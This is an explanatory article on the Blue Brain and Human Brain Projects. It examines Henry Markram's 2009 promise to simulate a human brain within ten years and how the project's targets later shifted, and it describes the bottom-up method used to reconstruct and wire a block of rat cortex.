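# The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects and the promise to simulate a human brain within ten years

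## What were the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project?

The Blue Brain Project was a Swiss research programme that ran from 2005 to 2024 and built detailed computer models of rodent brain tissue. The Human Brain Project was a much larger European programme that grew out of it and ran from 2013 to 2023. Its founders proposed to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started both projects. In July 2009, he said that scientists could build a brain in a computer within ten years. Neither project produced a simulated human brain.

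How badly the forecast missed depends on what counts as a brain in a computer. The phrase can mean several things, some far harder to build than others, and telling them apart requires a little biology.

### Neurons, synapses and columns

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal along a long fibre called the axon. The signal is a brief pulse of voltage, called a spike or an action potential. Where the axon of one neuron meets another neuron, there is usually a synapse, a junction where the first cell releases a chemical that raises or lowers the second cell's voltage. A neuron gets input from thousands of others this way. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and most neuroscientists think that a good part of learning consists of these changes.

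The voltage comes from ion channels, pores in the cell's surface that let charged atoms through. The channels open, close or briefly lock depending on the voltage around them, as the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* explains, and this shapes the signal. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for these currents and showed that two types of channel are enough to produce a spike. Real cells have many more types, and Markram (2006), in the article that set out the plan for Blue Brain, counted over 20 ion channel genes behind the electrical variety of one class of cortical neuron.

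The standard estimate is that a human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, but the evidence for it is thin. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true mean runs from about 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and got results that imply a mean between 61 and 73 billion, which barely overlaps the first range. Before 2009 people quoted 100 billion, as Markram did in 2006, but no clear study supported that figure. The number of synapses is known only to an order of magnitude. With thousands per neuron, the total is something like 10^14 (a hundred trillion), or several times that. This uncertainty matters little to the argument over simulation, because even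 a 50 per cent error in the neuron count is small compared with the other unknowns.

According to figures collected in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an adult mouse has 63 to 70 million neurons. A human has well over a thousand times as many. About 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which is best known for coordinating movement. Only about 8.6 million are in the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain, which handles much of perception and, in humans, much of language and planning. Even a complete simulation of the mouse neocortex would therefore leave out most of the mouse's neurons.

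Blue Brain started with a neocortical column, a small cylinder of tissue that runs through all the layers of the neocortex. In the two-week-old rats that Markram's laboratory studied, a column was about half a millimetre across and 1.5 millimetres tall, and it held some 10,000 neurons. A human brain has as many neurons as eight or nine million of these columns. Blue Brain treated the column as a repeating unit, so that one good model could serve, with variations, as a template for other regions, ages and eventually species.

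Markram based the column's dimensions on the spread of the dendrites of one type of large cell in the fifth layer. This anatomical measure doesn't establish whether the cells inside the cylinder work together as a functional unit, which neuroscientists have long debated. The Blue Brain Project itself lists, under 2008, an article on the continuing debate over the size and location of functional columns.

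### What it means to simulate a brain

A brain simulation is a computer model of the activity of all or part of a nervous system, at a chosen level of detail. The computer stores the state of every modelled cell, chiefly its voltage, and a list of which cells connect to which and how strongly. It then moves time forward in small steps, thousands for each second of brain activity. At each step it calculates the currents flowing into every cell, adjusts the voltages, notes which cells have fired, and delivers their spikes to the target cells after a suitable delay.

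A connectome is a complete map of a brain's neural connections. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that, as of 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre, out of more than 400 in the whole brain. Anyone simulating a larger piece has to infer its wiring from statistics.

The important words in the definition are "at a chosen level of detail". At the coarse end, one number can stand for the average firing rate of a whole population of cells. A point neuron is finer: it treats each cell as a single unit that sums its inputs and fires when the sum gets high enough. In the commonest version the voltage V follows one equation,

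τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

where I is the incoming current, R the cell's resistance, V₀ the voltage at rest and τ the time the cell takes to forget an input. When V reaches a threshold the model records a spike and resets V. The cell has no shape, so it makes no difference where on the dendrites an input arrives.

A detailed neuron model represents the neuron's shape by dividing its branches into short compartments. Each compartment has its own voltage and ion channels, and the model computes the currents through the channels and between neighbouring compartments. The most advanced model of this kind that Markram cited in 2006 had 3,650 neurons with about 100 compartments each. His own software could handle tens of thousands of neurons, with up to 10,000 compartments per neuron and more than a dozen types of channel in each compartment.

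The next level of detail below the detailed neuron is molecular. It includes the proteins and chemical messengers that govern how many channels a cell has and how its synapses change. Some simulations reach this level for small volumes. Markram acknowledged that simulating individual atoms was out of the question. The most powerful supercomputers of the time needed days to simulate one microsecond of protein folding.

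Complex neurons take more computing power to simulate than simple ones, so a neuron count is a poor measure of a simulation unless the neurons' complexity is also given. Markram estimated that Blue Brain's first supercomputer could simulate up to 100,000 highly complex neurons or 100 million simple ones. A mouse has fewer than 100 million neurons, but nobody in 2006 would have said that the laboratory in Lausanne could simulate a mouse brain.

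Markram objected to point neurons because there are always many ways to engineer a function, so a simple model may do what a circuit does but in the wrong way. A model may need only the details that make a difference to what the brain does, but nobody knows which ones those are. Zanichelli and colleagues name several candidates beyond neurons and synapses, including glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), hormones, and the slow chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. They call which details matter "a strictly empirical question", and it was still open twenty years after Blue Brain began.

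### Simulation, emulation and general AI

People who talked about building a brain often ran three goals together.

The most modest is a simulation that biologists can use as an instrument. They could block one type of channel in the model and see what happens to the rest of the circuit, or test an idea about what goes wrong in a disease. Such a model has to predict measurements but doesn't have to think or behave, so a block of tissue may be enough.

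A whole-brain emulation is a model of an entire brain that is faithful enough to reproduce its behaviour, not only its statistics. Zanichelli and colleagues require the model to match the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and they count a brain as whole if the model includes at least 90 per cent of its neurons. They use "simulation" for a model that matches the outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary, which can write in the diarist's style but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

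Blue Brain's models don't fit that scheme well. The team copied causal mechanisms at the level of ion channels and synapses, but a cylinder of cortex with no body has hardly any behaviour for a model to match. The broader, everyday sense of "simulation" suits such models better.

The project's own descriptions also changed. Fan and Markram (2019), in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, gave the goal as "a digital copy of the brain", which they contrasted with an arbitrary model that might imitate some of its functions. By 2024, the Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* described the mouse models as averages and "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". An average brain can be a good research tool, but it does not have any particular mouse's memories, and researchers would have to test whether it behaves like a mouse at all.

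General AI is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, however it is built. A working emulation of a human brain would presumably qualify, but so might a machine whose internal workings are nothing like a brain's.

All three goals were present from the start. Markram gave Blue Brain the aim of simulating mammalian brains with high biological accuracy and, ultimately, of studying how biological intelligence emerges. He contrasted it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. In Blue Brain, he wrote, processors would act like neurons, "allowing a fundamentally different form of intelligence to emerge". In the same article, he said the project could also test treatments for brain disease and provide circuit designs for industry. The proposal for the Human Brain Project combined similar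 goals of understanding the human brain and its diseases and eventually emulating its computational capabilities. However, a laboratory could fully achieve the biological aim without producing anything that thinks.

### Markram, EPFL and IBM

Markram began as an experimentalist. Born in South Africa in 1962, he earned his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in Israel and became known for his work on synapses. In the 1990s, he and Bert Sakmann's group in Heidelberg showed that the order in which two connected neurons fire, to within milliseconds, affects how strong their connection becomes. In 2002 he moved to the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland and founded its Brain Mind Institute. By 2006 his laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of neocortical neurons and their connections. Blue Brain was largely a plan to combine those recordings.

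IBM's main contribution was the computer, a prototype Blue Gene/L that EPFL installed under an agreement of June 2005. EPFL bought it at a reduced price because IBM wanted to see how scientific applications would run on it. The machine had 8,192 processors and a peak speed of 22.4 trillion operations a second.

Blue Brain remained a Swiss project. The federal government paid for it, EPFL housed it, and its models were mostly of rats and later of mice. The Human Brain Project was a Flagship, a ten-year European programme planned at about €1 billion, with part of the money to come from outside the EU budget. The Blue Brain team assembled the European project's consortium in 2010, coordinated the bid and supplied the approach to simulation. After Markram lost the leadership of the European project in 2015, the two projects diverged. Blue Brain continued to work on the mouse brain, while the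 Human Brain Project concentrated on shared tools for researchers.

The "Human Brain Project" in Markram's 2006 article is an older American programme for brain databases, unrelated to the European project of the same name.

### Dates

- **2005:** EPFL and IBM signed their agreement in June, and Blue Brain began on 1 July.
- **2009:** In July Markram made the ten-year claim.
- **2013:** On 28 January the European Commission announced that it had chosen the Human Brain Project as one of its two Flagships. Work started in October.
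- **2014:** In July neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter of protest against the project.
- **2015:** After a review, a larger board replaced the three-member executive committee that Markram had led. In October Blue Brain published its reconstruction of a small block of young rat cortex in the journal *Cell*.
- **2023:** The Human Brain Project ended on 30 September. It left behind EBRAINS, a digital platform that, as Healthcare in Europe's *Neuroscience project completes 10-year runtime* reported, gives researchers access to tools, models and data.
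- **December 2024:** The Blue Brain Project closed, with an independent foundation to offer virtual laboratories for simulation from 2025.

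## What exactly was promised, and for when?

Markram made the ten-year claim in the last half-minute of a 14-minute talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, on 22 July 2009. TED talks are meant for a general audience and are published online. In *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) said he hoped his listeners were at least partly convinced "that it is not impossible to build a brain", and added, "We can do it within 10 years". He said that if the team succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED in ten years to talk to them.

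### "A brain" or "a human brain"

The BBC's report of the talk quoted him as saying "a human brain". The word "human" matters because simulating a whole mouse brain by July 2019 would have fulfilled a promise to build "a brain", though a mouse has less than a thousandth as many neurons as a human.

The rest of the talk makes it fairly clear that Markram meant a human brain. In his first sentence he described the mission as building a "detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He then said that his team had a proof of concept on a small part of the rodent brain and was "scaling the project up to reach the human brain". One of his three reasons for doing it was that two billion people suffer from mental disorders. The conference's own blurb mentioned a supercomputer that models all of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, a figure that fits a human brain. So the BBC's wording adds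 little to what Markram himself said. Still, in the sentence with the date he said only "a brain". Read generously, that commits him only to a mammal's brain, since the talk was about the neocortex.

Markram said "We can do it", which is a claim about what is possible, and by saying "if we do succeed" he admitted that the team might fail. He gave no probability, so nobody can score his forecast in the usual way, by comparing the stated odds with what happened. He did sound confident about the science. He told the audience that a handful of equations was enough to simulate the activity of the neocortex, and that the team needed "a very big computer".

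In September 2009 Markram went further and said that the only uncertainty was financial. That makes the claim easier to test, because a failure can't be blamed on the science being harder than expected. He was predicting a simulated brain within ten years if the money was provided. The European Union eventually paid €607 million towards the Human Brain Project, a very large sum for neuroscience. But Markram wrote in 2012 that the final cost would probably match or exceed the roughly $3 billion spent on the Human Genome Project, so a defender could argue that the condition was never met. When he explained the delay in 2020, however, he began with the shortage of shared experimental data, not with money.

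### The dates that followed

In October 2010 the Human Brain Project consortium set out its proposal for the Flagship programme. It gave its main goal as "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain", but no date for completing such a simulation. The consortium meant to "completely solve the technological challenges" of simulating the brain down to its molecules, and to design and build an exascale computer, one that performs at least 10^18 operations a second. It also planned to connect its models to robots and compare their memory and intelligence with those of animals and people.

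The proposal was far more modest about behaviour than Markram's talk fifteen months earlier, in which he offered TED a hologram that could hold a conversation. The consortium wrote that it would be "a major breakthrough" if a detailed brain model could steer round obstacles or remember where a reward was.

By early 2012 the project was one of six finalists for the European money, and Markram was defending it before sceptical colleagues in Bern. Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, first published in *Nature* that February, reported that Blue Brain had linked about 10,000 model neurons into a column by 2008 and had since simulated 100 connected columns. A model of the whole human brain would need roughly an exascale computer. Markram expected such machines by the 2020s, since computing power was doubling about every 18 months. One Zurich researcher told Waldrop that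 all of neuroscience would be in trouble in ten years, when the "implied predictions" failed and politicians remembered them.

In June 2012 the predictions became explicit. Markram (2012), in a *Scientific American* article under his own name, wrote that the first human brain simulations might be up and running by the end of the decade. He was more specific here than in the talk, and in some ways more careful:

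- The model would represent individual cells. Simulating every molecule would be out of reach even for an exascale computer.
- It would start at some arbitrary age and skip the years in which a child's brain develops. The team would still have to build the machinery that let it change with experience.
- The "litmus test" would come when the team connected it to a virtual body in a virtual world. Only then could anyone teach it skills and judge whether it was truly intelligent.
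- All of this depended on funding, which he called the likely main limit.

He was blunter in *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain*, a Live Science interview he gave in the same period, as a finalist. He said early human brain models would be "nowhere near as intelligent as humans" and would learn in slow motion even on an exascale machine. So by 2012 he had in effect withdrawn the promise of the hologram, since a simulated human brain could now count as a success without being able to do much.

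The 2012 article also casts doubt on the date in the talk. Markram wrote that simulating a human brain would require an exascale computer, and that such computers were expected around 2020. The ten years he had given at TED ended in July 2019, slightly before then. He also acknowledged that a tool for simulating the human brain might be "a long way off". According to the magazine's even vaguer summary box, by 2020 digital brains might represent the workings of a single brain cell "or even the whole brain".

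### The milestone chart

The *Scientific American* article came with a chart, which the magazine credited to Waldrop's piece in *Nature*. It gave a year for each step:

- **2005:** a single neuron.
- **2008:** a neocortical column of 10,000 neurons.
- **2011:** a "mesocircuit" of 100 columns, or about a million neurons.
- **2014:** a complete rodent brain of 100 mesocircuits, or about 100 million neurons.
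- **2023:** a complete human brain, 1,000 times the size of the rodent brain.

The last two dates were not an invention of the magazine's artists. Markram had used them himself in a lecture in 2011.

The chart is a better forecast than anything in the talk because it has intermediate steps that people could check. It also projects very rapid growth, with the models growing 10,000-fold between 2008 and 2014 and another 1,000-fold by 2023. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 16-fold in the first period and 64-fold in the second. The rest of the growth would have had to come from bigger machines and more efficient software.

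The first real test came in 2014, when the team missed its target of a complete rodent brain. The major reconstruction that Blue Brain published in 2015 covered a small block of young rat cortex. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the miss, at least by Markram's own reckoning. He had written in 2012 that existing petascale machines, a thousandth as fast as an exascale computer, were enough for a rat brain at the level of cells. Anyone who had kept the chart could have seen within a year or so of the Flagship's launch that the 2023 date was at risk.

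### The launch and the grant

When the Human Brain Project started in October 2013, the target date being cited was 2023. Swissinfo's *Neuroscientists count on technology evolution* described the project as a venture "to build a working computer model of the human brain by 2023". EPFL's own announcement that month, *The Human Brain Project has begun* (2013), set the much safer goal of developing methods that would enable a deep understanding of how the brain operates. A year later, EPFL's *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One* (2014) called a simulation on the scale of the human brain the "ultimate goal" and said the ten years would pave the way for it. Under that wording, the project could finish on schedule without simulating a brain.

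The 2014 wording is close to what the project had formally agreed to do. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review by five outside experts for the European Commission, quotes the aim from the original grant proposal. It was to build "an integrated ICT infrastructure" (information and communications technology) for a worldwide research effort, "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The quoted aim sets no date for this emulation. It also may not require a copy of the brain, since a chip that recognises patterns as efficiently as neurons do might go some way towards it.

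The first grant agreement was narrower still. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it covered a 36-month "ramp-up phase" in which the partners had to deliver first versions of six computing platforms, for brain data, brain simulation, supercomputing, medical data, brain-inspired chips and robotics. They also had to set up an institute for theoretical neuroscience and run pilot projects to show that the platforms were useful. The stated goals for the phase did not include a simulated human brain.

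### What would have counted as success?

The table sets out what each statement would need in order to come true.

| Statement | Scale | Detail | Behaviour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram, TED talk, July 2009 | Human brain; any mammal's brain on the loosest reading | "Detailed, realistic", with individual neurons and synapses | Able to talk, if the hologram counts | July 2019 |
| Human Brain Project, proposal, October 2010 | The technology to simulate a whole human brain | Down to molecules | Robots compared with animals and people | None |
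| Markram, article, June 2012 | First simulations of the human brain | Cells, not molecules | None at first; tests in a virtual body later | About 2020 |
| Chart in the same article | Complete rodent brain, then complete human brain | Enough for "vital scientific research" | None stated | 2014, then 2023 |
| Swissinfo, launch report, October 2013 | Human brain | Not stated | A "working" model | 2023 |
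| CORDIS, first grant, 2013 | Six computing platforms | Not applicable | "Ultimately", the brain's computational capabilities | 36 months for the platforms; none for the rest |
| EPFL, project release, 2014 | A simulation on the scale of the human brain | Not stated | Not stated | Some time after the ten years |

On a strict reading, the 2009 promise required a detailed model of a whole human brain, able to talk, by July 2019. It failed on both scale and behaviour, however detailed the model of a piece of rodent cortex was. The science journalist Ed Yong marked the anniversary in *The Atlantic*, and Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019) reprinted his opening, which included the sentence "He did not succeed." The later deadline was also missed. As the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* reported that it had not built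 an entire human brain in a computer.

The promise fails even if we drop the hologram, accept a mouse in place of a human, and extend the deadline to 2023. In *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, a 2020 interview for the website Technology Networks, Mackenzie asked Markram when he would start on the human brain. Markram answered that it was "not yet on the Blue Brain's roadmap" and would need a computer 1,000 times more powerful than the one his team was using. He expected a first draft of the whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028, whereas the 2012 chart gave 2014 as the date for a complete rodent brain.

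The 2012 forecast came true only if any simulation spanning the whole human brain counts, even one without individual cells. Some of the Human Brain Project's models, described by Pipa and colleagues, do cover the whole brain, and one has been used to compare the waking brain with the brain under anaesthetic. These models simulate whole populations of neurons together instead of individual cells, so they need far less computing power. But Markram had specified cells, which were the reason he needed an exascale computer. He had also spent years arguing that simplified models give no assurance that they work as the brain does, so counting them as his success would mean accepting the method he had rejected.

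The project met the infrastructure half of the grant's aim by building its six platforms and merging them into EBRAINS, its digital research platform. The other half has no deadline, but Pipa and colleagues judged that linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour was "still in its early phase".

### Markram's defence

In the same 2020 interview, Mackenzie said Markram had told TED he would build the brain in ten years, and asked him whether he had failed. Markram did not dispute the quotation. He said his team had not yet completed a digital brain but had passed most of the key milestones and was now "very close to this goal". He described his statements as "more vision statements of what we would like to do". He said the media's version of the goal was quite different from the goals in the grants, which had specified scientific milestones, each with its own tasks. He added that independent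 scientists regularly checked Blue Brain's progress against its plan.

The 2013 grant agreement was for platforms, and the 2010 proposal was to "pave the way". Someone who read only the official documents would not have expected a finished simulation of a human brain by 2019 or 2023.

Blaming the media is much less convincing. Markram himself said "within 10 years" in his TED talk, after opening with the human brain, and he wrote "by the end of this decade" in his 2012 article. Reporters did exaggerate some things. At the 2012 meeting in Bern he protested that he had never said the project would replace animal experiments, and Waldrop reported critics' complaints that press coverage left that impression. But the press had some basis for it, because one of the reasons Markram gave in the TED talk for building the model was that "we cannot keep doing animal experimentation forever". The mediators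 who examined the project after the 2014 protest evidently thought the project was partly responsible for the problem. They told the consortium to set objectives it could achieve in the time available, and to communicate them "clearly and faithfully".

"Vision statement" is a fair description of the hologram, a flourish at the end of a talk. The term could just about cover "we can do it within 10 years", with its "can" and its "if". It does not fit the 2012 chart, which gives a year, a size and a level of computing power for each step. It also does not fit the remark that only the money was uncertain, because someone describing a mere hope would have had other uncertainties to mention.

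Markram also told Mackenzie that an ambitious timeline is useful because it forces scientists to work out what reaching the goal would take. He may well have meant the ten years as a target to organise the work, with no strong view on whether the team would meet it. Many engineering projects set dates this way. But in 2009 Markram did not say whether the date was a target or a forecast, so his audience could not tell which he meant.

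## How was a brain to be built in a computer?

Blue Brain's method was bottom-up reconstruction. The team measured cells and synapses, built a model from the measurements and observed the resulting activity, without starting from a theory of what the tissue does. Markram outlined the procedure in 2006, and Markram, Muller and colleagues gave the fullest account in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). They modelled a small block of cortex from two-week-old rats, in the area that handles sensation from the hind leg.

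The choice of tissue was practical. Markram explained that cells are easiest to see under the microscope at that age. Mice would have offered better genetic tools, but their neurons are too small for the dendritic recordings he needed.

### From slices to cell types

The work began with slices of living cortex 0.3 millimetres thick. A researcher pressed the tip of a fine glass pipette against a neuron, injected current, recorded how the voltage responded, and let a stain fill the cell so that its branches would show up later. Markram and colleagues recorded and labelled more than 14,000 neurons this way. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify their shape, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions.

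Slicing cuts off branches, so a program restored the missing ends. Another program then cloned each traced cell, with slightly different branch angles and lengths. This let about a thousand tracings supply the shapes for a block of 31,000 neurons.

The team sorted the cells by layer and shape into 55 types. They had no tracing for a few rare types, so they used a similar cell from a neighbouring layer. They also gave more than 3,900 neurons a standard set of current pulses and found 11 firing patterns, such as steady firing, bursts and stuttering. Ten of the patterns belonged to inhibitory neurons, which lower the voltage of their targets. Excitatory neurons, which raise it, made up 87 per cent of the cells and all showed the remaining pattern. Combining shapes with firing patterns gave 207 types of neuron.

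### The equation inside each neuron

A traced neuron is only a shape. To make it behave electrically, the modellers divided it into compartments and gave each one a version of the equation that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, extended to branching cells by the work of Wilfred Rall. For a single compartment it reads:

C dV/dt = − Σ gₖ·oₖ·(V − Eₖ) − g_L·(V − E_L) − Σ gₛ(t)·(V − Eₛ) + Σ gⱼ·(Vⱼ − V) + I

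The left side is the rate at which charge builds up on the membrane, and the right side is the sum of the currents that supply it.

- **V** is the voltage across the membrane and **t** is time. **C** is the capacitance, the charge that the membrane stores per volt.
- **gₖ** is the conductance of ion channel type k when all its channels are open, so it depends on how many channels the compartment has. **oₖ** is the fraction open at the moment, between 0 and 1. **Eₖ** is the voltage at which current through that channel type stops, roughly +50 millivolts for sodium channels and −90 for potassium channels.
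- **g_L** and **E_L** are the same quantities for a constant leak through the membrane.
- **gₛ(t)** is the conductance that synapse s opens for a few milliseconds or longer after a spike arrives, and **Eₛ** is the voltage towards which it pulls the cell.
- **Vⱼ** is the voltage of neighbouring compartment j, and **gⱼ** is how easily current flows between the two.
- **I** is any current that an experimenter injects.

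The open fraction changes with the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote it as oₖ = mᵖ·h^q, where m and h describe gates that open and close, and p and q are small whole numbers (3 and 1 for the sodium channel they studied). Each gate follows

dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τ(V)

where m∞ is the value at which the gate would settle if the voltage stayed at V, and τ is the time it takes to get close. The equation for h has the same form. These gates produce the spike. When input raises V, sodium channels open and sodium flows in, which raises V further and opens more of them. Within about a millisecond they lock shut, potassium channels open, and the voltage falls back.

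Filling in the equation takes several kinds of measurement. The traced shape gives the membrane area, and with it C and gⱼ. The concentrations of ions inside and outside the cell give Eₖ. Separate experiments on each type of channel give m∞ and τ. gₖ is the hardest to get because it depends on how densely each type of channel covers each part of the cell.

Markram and colleagues estimated those densities rather than measuring them. They put up to 13 types of channel into a traced neuron and had a program search for the densities that best reproduced the recorded cell's behaviour, such as the height, width and frequency of its spikes. They copied the densities it found into other neurons of the same type, tested the resulting models with stimuli that the search had not used, and kept the roughly 40 per cent that behaved within the range of real cells. That left 121,231 different model neurons.

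Automating this step was a real advance. In 2005, according to Markram, modelling a single neuron took a powerful computer and a three-year doctoral project. But a search like this can find densities that give the right spikes yet differ from those in the real cell. Markram objected to point neurons because there are always many ways to engineer a function, and to some extent that objection applies here too.

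### Filling the block and wiring it up

This part of the rat's cortex has no visible boundaries between columns, so Markram and colleagues next had to decide how big a block to build. They placed model neurons in ever wider cylinders until, at a radius of 0.21 millimetres, further widening barely increased the density of dendrites at the centre. With a height of 2.08 millimetres, the block held about 31,000 neurons, three times as many as the column planned in 2006. Software scattered the cells within their layers at the measured densities and picked a traced or cloned shape to suit each position.

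Real neurons connect where an axon passes close to another cell. *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits* (Reimann, King and colleagues, 2015) gave the rules for connecting the simulated neurons. A supercomputer searched the block for every place where an axon came within 2.5 micrometres of a possible target for an excitatory synapse, or within 0.5 micrometres for an inhibitory one. It found about 600 million of these touches. Turning them all into synapses would have put about 18 times too many on each stretch of axon.

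Reimann and colleagues tried deleting touches between neurons at random until the density was right, but most of the connected pairs ended up sharing a single synapse. In recordings from real cortex, about 90 per cent of neuron pairs have no connection, and the rest share several synapses. Accepting only closer touches failed in much the same way.

A constraint on the total helps to narrow the possibilities. For the axons of any one type of neuron,

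Σ S·P·N = L·B

where the sum runs over all types of target. N is the number of target cells within reach, P the probability of a connection with one of them, and S the average number of synapses in a connection. L is the length of the axon, and B is the number of boutons per unit of length (boutons are the swellings on an axon where it forms synapses). Both sides count the same synapses, once from the targets' end and once from the axon's. An axon has only so many boutons, so every extra synapse onto one type of cell leaves one fewer for the others. Reimann and colleagues compared the problem to a Sudoku.

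However, S and P appear only as a product, so the equation can't distinguish many weak connections from a few strong ones. The rule that connections always have several synapses settles that, and the program applied it in three rounds of pruning:

1. It deleted a random share of all touches, which trimmed the pairs that had far too many.
2. It deleted the connections that had too few touches left.
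3. It deleted whole connections at random until the number of boutons on the axons was right.

For types of connection that nobody had recorded, the program estimated the number of synapses from the number of touches. The program kept about one touch in 17, which left some 37 million synapses in 8 million connections. The average neuron contacted 255 others in the block, with 4.5 synapses each.

### Setting the synapses and switching it on

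Synapses also differ in how they respond to a series of spikes. Some weaken with each spike because they run short of the chemical they release, and others strengthen at first. Markram and colleagues described this with three numbers per synapse: the share of its stored chemical that a spike releases, how long the store takes to refill, and how long the strengthening lasts. In one weakening type, each spike uses about half the store, which then takes about two-thirds of a second to recover.

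Once firing patterns are included, the block has 27,625 types of connection, far too many to measure, so the team used five rules instead. One was that connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, always weaken. Another was that any connection the other rules didn't cover belonged to the most common type.

When the team used published values for the strength of synapses, the responses in the model were too small. They concluded that experiments had underestimated synaptic strength, by a factor of about three for excitatory connections and two for inhibitory ones, and raised the values until the model matched recordings from nine types of connection. There was independent reason to doubt the published values, because a pipette at the cell body misses part of a current that starts far out on a dendrite. Even so, the team adjusted the values to fit the data, and the paper's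 claim that it reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning" applies only to the later tests on the whole circuit.

With the synapses in place, the team could run the model, but an isolated block of cortex has little to make it fire. The team estimated that 80 per cent of the synapses on its neurons come from cells outside the block. They therefore injected a steady current into every cell, or sent artificial spikes along model fibres from the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. Then they compared the model's activity with recordings they had not used to build it. They also used the model to predict how slices would respond to a lower level of calcium, and confirmed the prediction in new recordings.

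The missing inputs remained a problem in later versions. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* (2024) studied simulated groups of cells that fire together, using a model of 211,712 neurons that lacked most of their synapses. Random input into every cell body replaced input from the rest of the brain. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe how to set the amount of random input in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*. A companion paper on the anatomy, by Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), takes its cell densities from a brain atlas.

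### The bet that rules can replace measurements

This approach assumes that researchers can predict missing data from sparse data and good rules. Critics had objected that a brain's 100 trillion synapses are impossible to measure. Markram agreed in 2012, and said that this was why his team was not going to measure them all. He argued that evolution and development build every brain by a set of rules, and that finding these rules is much easier than mapping everything they produce. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* concluded that experimenters should ask for the "minimal, not maximal" data needed to reconstruct a brain.

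If Markram was right, experimenters would be spared a great deal of work, because the 55 shape types allow 3,025 kinds of connection and only a handful had been studied. Some evidence supports him. Combining different measurements in one model can expose errors that each laboratory would miss on its own. Published densities of neurons in rat cortex, for example, ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too low to account for the number of synapses. When Markram and colleagues counted again, they found about 109,000.

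The tests of the predictions are less impressive than they look. The model implied a total of 184 million synapses in the block, including those from cells outside it, and a separate electron microscope study gave 182 million. But the team had calculated the number of synapses from outside cells by filling the space on the dendrites left over by synapses between cells in the block. The total would therefore have been the same for any number of synapses between those cells, as long as they fitted on the dendrites. The match supports the estimate of how much room the dendrites have, but it is not evidence that the right cells are connected.

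A better test is whether values borrowed from one kind of connection work for another. For ten types of connection that the team had not used to set the strengths, the correlation between model and experiment was 0.6, so the model accounted for about a third of the variation. That is respectable for a first draft, but not nearly accurate enough to replace measurement.

Modelling other parts of the brain also took new data and some improvisation. The team behind a later model of the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, adapted the same wiring program. According to *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus*, three types of cell made too many synapses on the bodies of pyramidal cells. The software couldn't prune synapses by location, so the team banned those synapses altogether. In a model of the thalamus, the bouton densities came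 from nine axons of one kind and two of another, according to *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles*. The model used the same published figure for how much the number of synapses varies for every connection.

The rules Markram described in 2012 also differ from the ones his team used. He meant the rules by which a fetus grows a brain, whereas the 2015 rules are regularities found in finished tissue, mostly from one region at one age. They can be used to estimate how often one type of cell connects to another, but not to identify which synapses a particular rat has strengthened by learning. The 2006 plan had included learning, but the 2015 model had none. It also left out glia, blood vessels and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits. These omissions may be tolerable in a model of average tissue, but a brain that is supposed to hold a conversation depends mostly on what it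 has learned.

### The computing plan

The simulation ran on NEURON, a program that solves the membrane equation compartment by compartment. Michael Hines, one of its developers, adapted it to run across Blue Gene's processors. A spike takes time to travel along an axon, so each processor can simulate its own neurons for a short while before it needs data from the others. It then sends out a message for every spike, with a delay that depends on the length of the axon. Using this delay, the model doesn't have to compute the voltage along the whole axon, and the 2015 version simulated only the first stretch, where the spike starts.

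At TED, Markram said that the calculations for one neuron take one laptop, so a column takes 10,000 laptops, and that IBM could pack those into something the size of a refrigerator. Blue Brain's first machine had 8,192 processors, but the comparison is fair. Each processor had a peak speed of about 2.7 billion operations a second, and Markram had written in 2006 that one could handle up to ten neurons if necessary. Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains* gave about a thousand neurons per processor for a later Blue Gene, which is hard to reconcile with neurons this detailed.

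Discover put the price of the later machine, which had four racks and just over 16,000 processors, at $2 million a rack. At one neuron per processor, simulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about five million of these machines and cost over $40 trillion.

Of course, Markram wasn't proposing to buy them. He expected computers to improve and the software to use them better. How fast a machine he would need depends on which of his statements one starts from:

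| Basis | Speed needed for a human brain |
|---|---|
| One Blue Gene processor per neuron, as in the TED talk | About 235 exaflops |
| A million times Blue Brain's first computer, as in the 2006 article | About 22 exaflops |
| An exascale computer, as in the 2012 article | About 1 exaflop |

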